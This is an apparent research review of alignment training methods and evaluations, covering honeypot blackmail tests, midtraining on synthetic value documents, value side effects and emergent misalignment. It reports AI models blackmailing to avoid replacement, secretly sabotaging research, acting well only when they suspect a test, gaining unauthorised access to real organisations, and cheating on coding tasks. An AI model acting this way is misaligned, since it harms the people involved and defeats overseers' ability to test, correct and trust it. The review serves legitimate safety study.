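A low rate of misconduct is less reassuring if the model detects that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues address one version of this worry well by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the published scenario couldn't have been in their pretraining data.

However, a model can recognise a test it has never read about. An inbox containing both news of a shutdown and proof of an affair looks contrived, and the researchers believe Claude took the scenario for a story. If so, both the original blackmail and the later restraint are weaker evidence of what the model would do to a real person.

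The advice data, such as conversations with a worried security architect, has the advantage of giving a model much less practice at spotting honeypots. Training on tens of thousands of synthetic honeypots could teach a model to recognize them, and it might then behave well only when it sees one. That would fit Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate and worse conduct elsewhere.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated research project that it had objected to. In 12 of 20 runs the model remarked that this might be an evaluation, and in 7 of those 12 it secretly sabotaged the work. It did the same in 4 of the 8 runs where it made no such remark. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely, and a model may suspect a test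 without writing that down.

A model might also behave well only when it expects someone to check. Neither the honeypots nor the wider audit can rule this out, because both involve observing the model. Kutasov and colleagues concede that a score of 0% on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety, and that their auditing can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. They recommend adversarial testing, monitoring models during training, and research on what happens inside them. A developer can at least compare a model's behaviour across versions of a scenario that differ only in how realistic they look.

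### Misconduct outside the tested scenarios

Later evidence confirms that good scores on the original honeypots don't rule out other kinds of misconduct. Lynch and colleagues describe simulations in which models from several companies sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. Opus 4.5, which scored perfectly on the original evaluation, interfered with the research project without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time.

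These rates can't measure how much the advice data contributed. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were working with, so a model may look better only because nobody found a version in which it would fail. The models also differ in many ways besides their training on ethics.

Misconduct has also affected real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a later review brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In the three original incidents, the prompt falsely described the environment as a simulation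 without internet access. Test recognition therefore carries another risk, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may do real harm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning, in which the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also suspects that flawed RL environments, which a model could pass by cheating, contributed. Kutasov and colleagues never claimed that advice data would stop a model from learning to cheat in such environments.

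Nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without the advice data, so the incidents don't show that it failed. Anthropic could find out by training a recent model with and without the advice data, keeping everything else the same, and running both versions through the same simulated scenarios.

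## Training on documents about values before fine-tuning

A set of examples usually fits more than one value. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on example answers that advise managers to compare applicants by their sales records and ignore their sex. The model could learn to treat people equally, to put profit first, or to keep the company out of court. All three principles lead to the same advice in every example, so the loss can't distinguish them. They may diverge when a manager asks about an excellent applicant who uses a wheelchair and would need a costly ramp. Preference pairs are ambiguous in the same way, because a fair-minded person and a cautious lawyer would often choose the same answer.

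The principle a model extends to new cases depends partly on what it has already learned about the character it is meant to play. Developers can try to set that principle in advance with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on machine-written blog posts, reports and stories that resemble pretraining text. They usually do this between pretraining and training on curated examples, a stage researchers call midtraining.

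### Two reasons for one taste in cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the idea with two specs that gave an assistant the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec justified these preferences by the value of affordable, accessible things, and the other by attachment to American culture. They trained one copy of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

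The two copies developed different values. The first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations covered none of these subjects.

The documents could have produced this difference on their own, since a model trained on many documents praising affordable things may favour them regardless of later fine-tuning. Alternatively, the documents may have changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations. Li and colleagues found a larger effect with the conversations than without them, but the conversations may also shift values by themselves.

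Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated these effects. They calculated

$$I = T_{11} - T_{01} - T_{10} + T_{00},$$

where $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value. The first subscript is 1 if the model trained on the documents, and the second is 1 if it trained on the cheese conversations. Suppose a model scores 0.30 with neither, 0.34 after the conversations alone, 0.50 after the documents alone and 0.60 after both. Then $I = 0.60 - 0.34 - 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.06$. Most of the gain comes from the documents directly, and only 0.06 depends on the combination.

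In the real data, $I$ was clearly positive in six of the twelve model-value pairs and marginally positive in a seventh. For Llama, it was 0.16 for the American value but −0.04 for affordability, which is indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues trained each model only once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. Still, the replication gives strong evidence that documents shift values directly, but only weak evidence that they change what a model learns from later examples.

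### Writing the documents

According to Baines and colleagues, most such projects, including that of Li and colleagues, use a similar method. Researchers split one spec into specific facts or values, then have a model write many varied documents that each reinforce a few of them.

Kutasov and colleagues use Claude to generate training documents based on its constitution. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It drafts several documents for each subtype with the constitution in its prompt, and a new instance of Claude criticises and rewrites every draft. Finally, Claude scores the documents for consistency with the constitution, and the team drops those with low scores.

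The instructions call for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution. But anything Claude says in a document must follow the constitution, because the model could learn from a bad example. The instructions also forbid invented facts about the outside world and overused names such as Chen. To teach fair hiring this way, a developer might generate a trade magazine's report on an assistant that declined to rank applicants by age, a forum thread in which recruiters argue about the decision, and a short story about an AI that runs a theatre's auditions.

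Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that the team spent weeks midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic documents without a positive result, and that the training often severely damaged the model's other abilities. Many of the early documents had the same plot, in which someone criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right. The team also suspects that if every document shows a situation that calls for a trait, the model learns to show the trait everywhere. They think it helped to plan each document around what trait it shows, how the trait appears and why the action expresses it. Their most successful source document also explained how to trade the traits off against each other and when not to follow them.

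### Less misconduct with fewer examples

Li and colleagues also ran a more serious test than the one about cheese, for which they wrote a spec about how a model should regard its own replacement. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge of its situation shouldn't trust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

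They trained two Qwen models on documents about this spec, then on single-turn conversations in which the assistant reasons and answers in line with it. The test was a honeypot evaluation like the one with Kyle, except that the model could avoid being replaced by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. These are the rates of misconduct:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
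| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The conversations contained no tools and no threat to the model, so the test changed the format, the model's role and the pressure on it. The topic changed much less, because the spec deals directly with self-preservation.

The benefit of the documents is much clearer for Qwen2.5 than for Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, the documents lowered Qwen2.5's rate from 48% to 3%, but Qwen3's only from 14% to 11%.

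Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. After training on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach the same rate of misconduct, not counting the documents themselves. For Qwen3, the advantage faded as the number of conversations with written reasoning grew, and misconduct ended near zero with or without the documents. A developer with plenty of good examples may therefore gain little from documents, at least on this test. But documents followed by conversations without written reasoning did better than conversations with reasoning alone, which is useful to developers who don't want to train a model's reasoning directly.

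### Explanations or more rules

Li and colleagues compared three specs written around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons and values behind each rule, and one broke each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

Adding either explanations or subrules to the rules reduced misconduct. The two differed most clearly in "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases after training on bare rules, 12% after training on rules with subrules and 2% after training on rules with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

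A hiring rule with no stated reason might forbid asking applicants whether they plan to have children. A recruiting agent could reason that the rule covers interviews but not searches of an applicant's social media. A subrule could ban such searches, but the agent might then guess an applicant's plans from her age. A spec that explains why the question is unfair, because it holds women back for something unrelated to their work, gives the agent a reason to avoid all of these. The experiment doesn't show that reasons make rules unnecessary, since all three specs contained the same rules.

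### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues used documents to train Claude itself. Three people worked on both projects, so the two aren't independent. The team suspected that Claude had taken the blackmail test for a story, so they showed a pretrained model the constitution and had it write stories about an AI that lives up to it. They then trained another model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat data. This reduced misconduct on the honeypots, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

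In a story, unlike a transcript, the narrator can describe what a character thinks and feels while deciding. To make use of this, the team wrote about 12,000 more stories in which an AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

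With a large set of constitution documents and an emphasis on such stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. That is a big improvement from text so unlike the test, but a model that blackmails someone in one run out of five is not safe to manage an inbox. The rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens. Training on exemplars of ethical advice had resulted in a lower rate of misconduct with far fewer tokens, but the model and the mix of tests were different, so this doesn't show which method is better. The team found that the gains from different kinds of data added up.

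In the first story experiment, the comparison model skipped the document stage. A model trained on an equal amount of unrelated fiction would have been a better control, for the same reason that PALMS needed one.

The researchers also tested whether the document format matters. They turned each document into a chat where a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content, lightly rephrased. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

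Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents in pretraining, while chat data mostly teaches it how to use those facts. If so, training on chats about an unfamiliar constitution might teach the model that the assistant invents things when asked about its values. They admit they don't fully understand the result. It favours documents for teaching what a constitution contains, but is weaker evidence about which format makes a model follow it.

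### Reciting values and adopting them

A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing many models trained on different document sets. The models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, so the team concludes that the models had internalised the content to some extent.

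The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the models differed in how many tokens of documents they had trained on, and a larger corpus could improve recall and conduct separately. The team also found that reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution without improving scores on the open-ended questions. Google DeepMind saw the same gap between recall and conduct at an earlier stage, when its first midtrained models could list the desired traits if asked for important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

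Kutasov and colleagues found a second sign of incomplete adoption. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained after fine-tuning on high-quality answers that followed the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it.

Perhaps the model has learned many facts about a character called Claude but doesn't always answer as that character. This fits the earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI another name. If a model has learned fairness as a fact about Claude, it may be less fair when a company deploys it as "Hannah, your hiring assistant". A developer can easily test this by running the same hiring cases under several names and comparing the decisions, which matter more than the model's answers to either form of the question.

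### Does it matter what the documents say?

The experiments with specs assume that a model takes on the values the documents describe. Evidence from training on documents about AI in general is mixed on this point.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went back further than midtraining and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They changed only the text about AI. In one version they filtered most of it out. In two others they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs choosing either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The test questions offered one acceptable and one harmful action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. For some questions the team had written matching documents, and for others it had not. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any fine-tuning:

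| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, much as replacing unwanted answers worked better than deleting them in Gemini's SFT data. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer doesn't have to retrain from scratch. The effect also persisted after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

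However, the test was close to the training data. For each question in the first column, the training data included about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and made the right choice. It included no such documents for the questions in the second column, but those questions used the same two-option format and asked about the same kinds of risk.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test of the same documents. The team trained one model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same number of tokens about badly behaved AIs. A third model was trained on neither set. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the models still ranked in the expected order,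 though the differences were smaller. On tests with agents, their average scores were about the same.

In the chat tests, surprisingly, both kinds of document left the model at least as well behaved as the third model. The kind of document made little difference on most tests, but documents about badly behaved AIs helped more on a test of concern for people's wellbeing. OpenAI suggests that either kind makes AI misconduct more salient, so the model learns good conduct faster in later training. It also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents make a model better at noticing tests. Tice and colleagues found, similarly, that after SFT and DPO their model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the harmful action less often than the one trained on ordinary data.

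Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) subtitled their paper on constitutional midtraining "Content presence drives alignment gains". According to Baines and colleagues, Cho, Tice and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure or face conflict after SFT. The subtitle's claim fits part of *Model Spec Midtraining*, where adding either reasons or subrules improved on a shorter spec. It fits less well with the advantage reasons had in preventing policy misuse, or with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that documents in the style of ordinary pretraining text worked better than other kinds.

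Li and colleagues got their best results from documents followed by examples of good conduct, and much worse results from documents alone. OpenAI left out such examples to isolate the effect of the documents, so its weak result with agents is roughly what one would expect from Li and colleagues' comparison. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with documents followed by fairly generic chat data, which is surprising given OpenAI's result. The results may differ because Kutasov and colleagues' documents described a detailed constitution for a named assistant, while OpenAI's put assorted fictional AIs in dilemmas. Nobody has yet trained one model on documents about a good constitution and another on documents about its opposite, then compared them as agents after the same fine-tuning.

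### What later training rewards

A gain from documents is only useful if it survives the rest of training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a small Claude model:

1. A baseline with ordinary SFT, mostly on mathematics, code and other harmless tasks.
2. A version trained on constitution documents, then given the same SFT.
3. A version trained on the documents, then on high-quality exemplars of harmless behaviour.
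4. A version trained on the documents, then on exemplars that answer questions about the model's values in line with the constitution.

All four versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. The team tracked them using honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated audit. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively behaving well.

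The first two versions differ only in the documents, so comparing them isolates the documents' effect. The other two also changed the exemplars, and no version had the better exemplars without the documents, so it's impossible to tell from this test how much each contributed in those versions. Kutasov and colleagues also say that the documents interact positively with reinforcement learning. A steady lead doesn't establish that, because the lead would also be steady if the two effects simply added up.

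The main limitation is that the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. The team chose this kind because it was the most likely to reduce misconduct, and it pushed all four models in the direction that the documents had already pushed three of them. This training didn't erase the three models' initial advantage, but the team didn't test rewards that favour misconduct, such as those for a coding task that a model can pass by cheating.

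Baines and colleagues studied what happens when later data conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the charter later required a different crew from the cheapest one, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with examples of choosing the cheapest crew in violation of the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

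The drop is less surprising given that the 164 conflicting exemplars were the only fine-tuning data that favoured either motive. The other 98% fitted both equally well. But real datasets may well have the same structure. If most hiring exemplars fit both fairness and profit, a few careless ones that favour profit could determine which motive the model learns. The altered model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so an interview about its values would not have revealed the change.

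The same weakness appeared, in a milder form, when the team repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on misconduct. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6% of the time with only good examples, 31% when 2% of the examples showed the opposite conduct, and 67% when 20% did, which is as bad as the original model. Without the documents, 2% bad examples raised the rate to 65%. The documents therefore reduced the harm from a few bad examples, but not from many. Li and colleagues' paper had shown a flatter curve. According to Baines and colleagues, that curve began at about 50% misconduct with no bad examples, instead of the 5% that the paper reports elsewhere, so the rate had little room to rise.

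The effect of these documents also depended on the training method that followed. In the shipping world, training on documents about the charter raised a Gemma model's use of it by 34 points when SFT followed, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning without written reasoning followed, although choosing by the charter or by price still led to the same crew in every training task. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

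In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the test that Kutasov and colleagues had not. They taught a small open model a constitution through documents, exemplars and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The earlier training slowed the model in learning to answer harmful requests but didn't prevent it, and it didn't stop the model from learning to cheat at coding tasks. The reasons the constitution gave for its rules made little difference, but those reasons were unusual. One version based even the rule against causing harm on America's interests. A constitution with better arguments might have held up longer. The model also learned to argue that its rules didn't apply to the current request, which is the policy misuse that explanations had reduced in Li and colleagues' experiment.

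## Training one value and measuring its effect on others

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a model on a value and then tested that same value. But training can change other values that the developer didn't intend to change. Arora and colleagues saw signs of this when fairness and justice language appeared together and all their models became more validating. Liu and colleagues measured these side effects on a much larger scale by training models on one value at a time and testing each model on 66 values.

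### One model for each value

The 66 values come from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Each is a short description of conduct, such as giving honest feedback on creative work even when the user hopes for praise. No value is named fairness, and the two closest are presenting several ethical perspectives fairly and being honest and considerate towards third parties while serving the user. The second would apply to the hiring case, because the applicants are third parties in the manager's conversation with the assistant.

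The researchers searched 334,610 preference pairs from six public datasets for pairs that fit each value. A Qwen model judged which answer in a pair better followed the value, and a pair qualified if the probabilities it gave to the two answers differed by at least 0.5. That gap measures the judge's confidence, so a small but obvious difference between answers could qualify. Seventeen values had too few qualifying pairs. The other 49 got 4,000 pairs each, and no pair was used for more than one value.

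For SFT, a Qwen model wrote 5,000 exemplars for each of the 66 values, under a system prompt that put that value above everything else. Liu and colleagues used these datasets to train two Olmo 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Before DPO, they ran SFT on each base model with examples that didn't involve any of the values. SFT and DPO together produced 460 trained models.

The test scenarios come from ConflictScope, a generator of value conflicts that Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*. Each of the 66 values appears in about 340 of the 11,188 scenarios. The tests are all conversations, and they differ from the training data mainly in topic, which shifts from the trained value to another.

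### Scoring a side effect

Let $a$ be a model's adherence to value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ its adherence afterwards. The generalisation score is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

Suppose training on honesty raises a model's consideration for third parties from 0.6 to 0.8. The most it could have gained was 0.4, so the score is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If consideration falls to 0.3 instead, the model has lost half of what it had, and the score is −0.5.

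The two scores are equal in size, although the fall is larger than the rise. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 would also score 0.5. An older version of the formula divided by $1-a$ for both rises and falls, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would have scored −6, whereas scores in the new version can't go below −1.

After DPO, the smaller Qwen model scored an average of 0.33 on the trained value, while other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. In raw adherence, the trained value gained 17 points and a typical untrained value moved by 10, which is a large side effect for data selected to teach a single value. In the worst case, a value lost 79% of its earlier adherence.

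Every scenario makes two values compete, so an action that serves one usually fails the other. If every action served exactly one of the two, average adherence would be one half for every model, however well it was trained. The test can therefore show that a model became more honest at the expense of tact, but not that it improved in every respect.

Some of the changes may also have little to do with the value being trained. Training on any 4,000 of these pairs might make a model's answers more direct, which would raise some values and lower others in all 49 versions. A control model trained on randomly chosen pairs would have helped test for this, both here and in Arora and colleagues' study.

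### Similar side effects in different models

Each set of 49 trained models gives a matrix of scores, with a row for each trained value and a column for each tested value. Liu and colleagues compared these matrices using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

The four models' matrices correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.93 after DPO and at 0.87 to 0.94 after SFT. But DPO matrices correlated with SFT matrices at only 0.58 to 0.69, even when they came from the same base model. The side effects therefore depended more on the data and training method than on the model.

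One possible reason is that the training also rewards whatever tends to accompany the value, as with Arora and colleagues' fairness pairs. If the honest answers in public datasets tend to be blunt, honesty training will teach any model to be blunt.

### Why written descriptions barely helped

Training hundreds of models to discover side effects is expensive, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to predict them before training. They first compared the values' written descriptions, using a text-embedding model. The model turns each description into a list of numbers, and descriptions with similar wording and subject matter get similar lists. The similarity between two descriptions correlated at only 0.05 with the transfer between the values.

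Similarity between the descriptions of two values may not predict how training on one affects the other. One of the 66 values is to ask necessary clarifying questions before starting a task, and another is to avoid asking unnecessary ones. Their descriptions share much of their vocabulary, but training on the first would probably lead to more questions and training on the second to fewer. The descriptions of substantive legal help and avoiding padding have little in common, but the same short, useful answer could express both.

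Prediction improved substantially when the researchers applied the same kind of text-embedding model to answers that followed or violated a value, instead of to the value's description. So part of the gain came from using examples of conduct and didn't require the model's internal activations. Methods that used these activations did better still, and the best reached a correlation of 0.45.

### Computing a persona vector

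Activations are the numbers a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of answer. For fairness, researchers would write one set of system prompts telling the model to be fair and another telling it to be unfair. The model would answer the same questions under both, and another model would remove answers that were incoherent or ignored the instruction. The vector at a given layer is then

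$$p_v=\bar h_{\text{for}}-\bar h_{\text{against}},$$

where $\bar h_{\text{for}}$ is the average activation on answers that follow the value and $\bar h_{\text{against}}$ the average on answers that oppose it. Much of what the two sets have in common, such as the subject of the questions, cancels out.

Liu and colleagues added 1.5 times the vector to the model's activations at different layers while it wrote new answers, and chose the layer where the answers followed the value most closely. This step also checks that the vector can influence the model's behavior.

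They compared two vectors by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(p,q)=\frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a toy model with two activations, fair answers might average (0.8, 0.5) and unfair ones (0.2, 0.1), so the fairness vector is (0.6, 0.4). If the honesty vector is (0.5, 0.5), the cosine is 0.98, and the prediction is that training on one value will raise the other. If the vector for agreeing with the user is (−0.4, 0.6), the cosine with fairness is 0, which puts the expected transfer between those two much lower.

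The cosine is the same in both directions, but transfer can differ. For example, training on honesty might raise consideration by 0.4 while training on consideration raises honesty by only 0.2. To estimate how much this asymmetry limits any symmetric measure, Liu and colleagues correlated each transfer matrix with a symmetrised version of itself. This ceiling averaged 0.89, so transfer was largely mutual, and asymmetry does not explain most of the gap between 0.45 and a perfect score.

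Noise may be part of the explanation. A pilot study, *may research note*, trained Olmo 2 7B on nine prohibitions, including bans on discrimination, stereotypes and white lies. When the training was repeated with different splits of the same data, the side effects correlated at about 0.8 with the original ones. The correlation was about 0.63 when a different model was trained, and 0.32 when persona vectors were used to predict the side effects. These figures are rough because they are based on only 72 pairs of prohibitions.

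If the side effects came mainly from accidental features of the training pairs, vectors computed from those pairs should predict the side effects much better than vectors computed from generic answers. In the larger study, the improvement was modest and not statistically significant. This counts somewhat against the bluntness explanation, though generic answers written for or against a value may give a clearer contrast than the training pairs do.

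### Where honesty and concern for others fall

Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors to sort 266 values from Claude's conversations into four groups:

- *Attunement* covers healthy relationships and the user's emotional growth.
- *Rigor* covers careful reasoning, objectivity and doing tasks well.
- *Stewardship* covers society's long-term welfare and consideration for third parties.
- *Integrity* covers professional norms, intellectual honesty and truth-seeking.

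Honesty and concern for third parties therefore fall into different groups. When the researchers sorted the 49 trained values the same way, training values in the same group tended to have similar side effects on other values. On a measure of how well the groups captured this similarity, they scored 2.6 standard deviations above random groups of the same sizes, compared with 1.0 and 1.6 for two earlier taxonomies.

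This suggests that a developer shouldn't count on honesty data to make a model considerate to job applicants. The pilot study hints at something similar for fairness. In a map of 20 of the starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI, justice appeared with free speech among values about society, separate from values about how an assistant deals with its user.

However, the boundaries between groups are not firm. When Liu and colleagues repeated the sorting with a smaller Qwen model, the agreement between the two groupings was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Two values in different groups may still influence each other, and the value about third parties requires both honesty and consideration.

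### What a correlation of 0.45 can guide

Suppose a developer picks two pairs of values at random and guesses that the pair with the more similar vectors will show more transfer. If similarity and transfer both roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 means the guess will be right about 65% of the time. Using written descriptions instead of vectors, the developer would be right about 52% of the time.

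That is good enough to decide what to test first. A developer about to train a recruiting assistant on fairness could compute vectors for 60 other values and write extra tests for the ten whose vectors point most strongly in the opposite direction, but would still need to test the other 50. *Where do LLM values come from* reached a similar conclusion about predicting value changes from particular training datasets. Its predictions correlated positively with the actual changes, but it warns about confounders.

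### Coherent sets of values under pressure

Real constitutions contain many values, so Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity over its 15 pairs of persona vectors. Each set had 12,000 preference pairs, 2,000 per value, and 300 test scenarios in which a value in the set conflicted with one outside it.

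The researchers then applied the prefill test, in which the conversation already contains a reply that violates the target value. In one scenario, a gardener in Charlotte asks for a firm yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost. The inserted reply confidently recommends light pruning and says there is no need to consult local experts. The user says "Tell me more", and the model can either continue the inserted advice or return to its trained values. If a model followed its values in 200 scenarios without the insertion and in 120 of those with it, its robustness would be 0.6.

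More coherent sets, as measured by persona vectors, produced more robust models, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherence based on written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which could easily be chance. Two other measures of robustness correlated with persona-vector coherence at 0.58 and 0.62, so the result doesn't depend on the exact formula for robustness.

The correlation is probably weaker among ordinary sets of values. Liu and colleagues drew 16 sets from each quarter of the coherence range, so very coherent and very incoherent sets were much more common than they would be by chance. These extreme cases make a trend easier to see. They also used only one base model.

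The cause is uncertain too. In a coherent set, all 12,000 pairs push the model in roughly the same direction, so it gets more training in one kind of conduct. Its values may hold up better under pressure because of that extra training, not because they fit together. The researchers corrected for how well each model followed its values without pressure, which only partly addresses this problem.

Improving coherence is also a poor reason to drop a value. Six values that all amount to pleasing the user would probably be very coherent, but a hiring assistant needs values that can conflict, such as helping the manager and treating applicants fairly. A developer who finds that these two conflict should write more examples of how to reconcile them and test how the model handles the conflict under pressure.

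### When narrow bad data spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more alarming side effect, known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reviews research on this effect, in which models trained on one narrow kind of misconduct went on to give harmful advice, deceive people and sabotage safety research.

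They also ran a version of the experiment themselves, fine-tuning models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One model had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The other had been through reinforcement learning that included rewards for good conduct. The table shows how much their scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Without prior RL | After RL with rewards for good conduct |
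|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In the first model, the damage was as large outside medicine as within it. In the second, medical advice still got much worse, but far less of the harm spread beyond medicine. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection, since the first model was trained without any.

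A common explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects among them. Someone who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice is probably dishonest in other ways, so a model that takes on this character will behave badly elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work in which pushing a model's activations along directions corresponding to toxic characters increased misconduct on many tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rely on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals and on particular datasets, so they may not hold more widely.

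Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, after harmful fine-tuning, some test questions revealed much more misconduct than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's activations before the fine-tuning, much as persona vectors partly predict transfer between values. A few spot checks could therefore miss the misconduct.

### When good data spreads

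Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They had a language model write realistic conversations covering 15 traits in 12 domains, from medicine to creative writing, with criteria for grading the answers. One trait was "universalizable fairness", applying standards that would still look fair if the people involved swapped identities. In the hiring case, the advice should be the same if the man and the woman changed places.

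These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A baseline model used the same amount of compute but trained only on ordinary data. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.764 for fairness and the baseline scored 0.532. The first model also scored higher for truthfulness (0.542 against 0.371) and for protecting the weaker party when power is unequal (0.724 against 0.499).

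The trained model also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Another model, trained on the same conversations but with rewards for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on a sample of ten evaluations. This is a better control than most studies of this kind have, because it shows that the improvement depended on the rewards and not just on the conversations.

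A stricter test used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Both the topic and the task differed from the training conversations, so this is strong evidence that good conduct can transfer.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar effect for SFT. A model previously trained only to be helpful became safer on kinds of harm that its new exemplars didn't cover. The ranking of the ethical perspectives behind the exemplars could change as the tests moved further from the training data, so the perspective that does best on familiar questions may not do best on unfamiliar ones.

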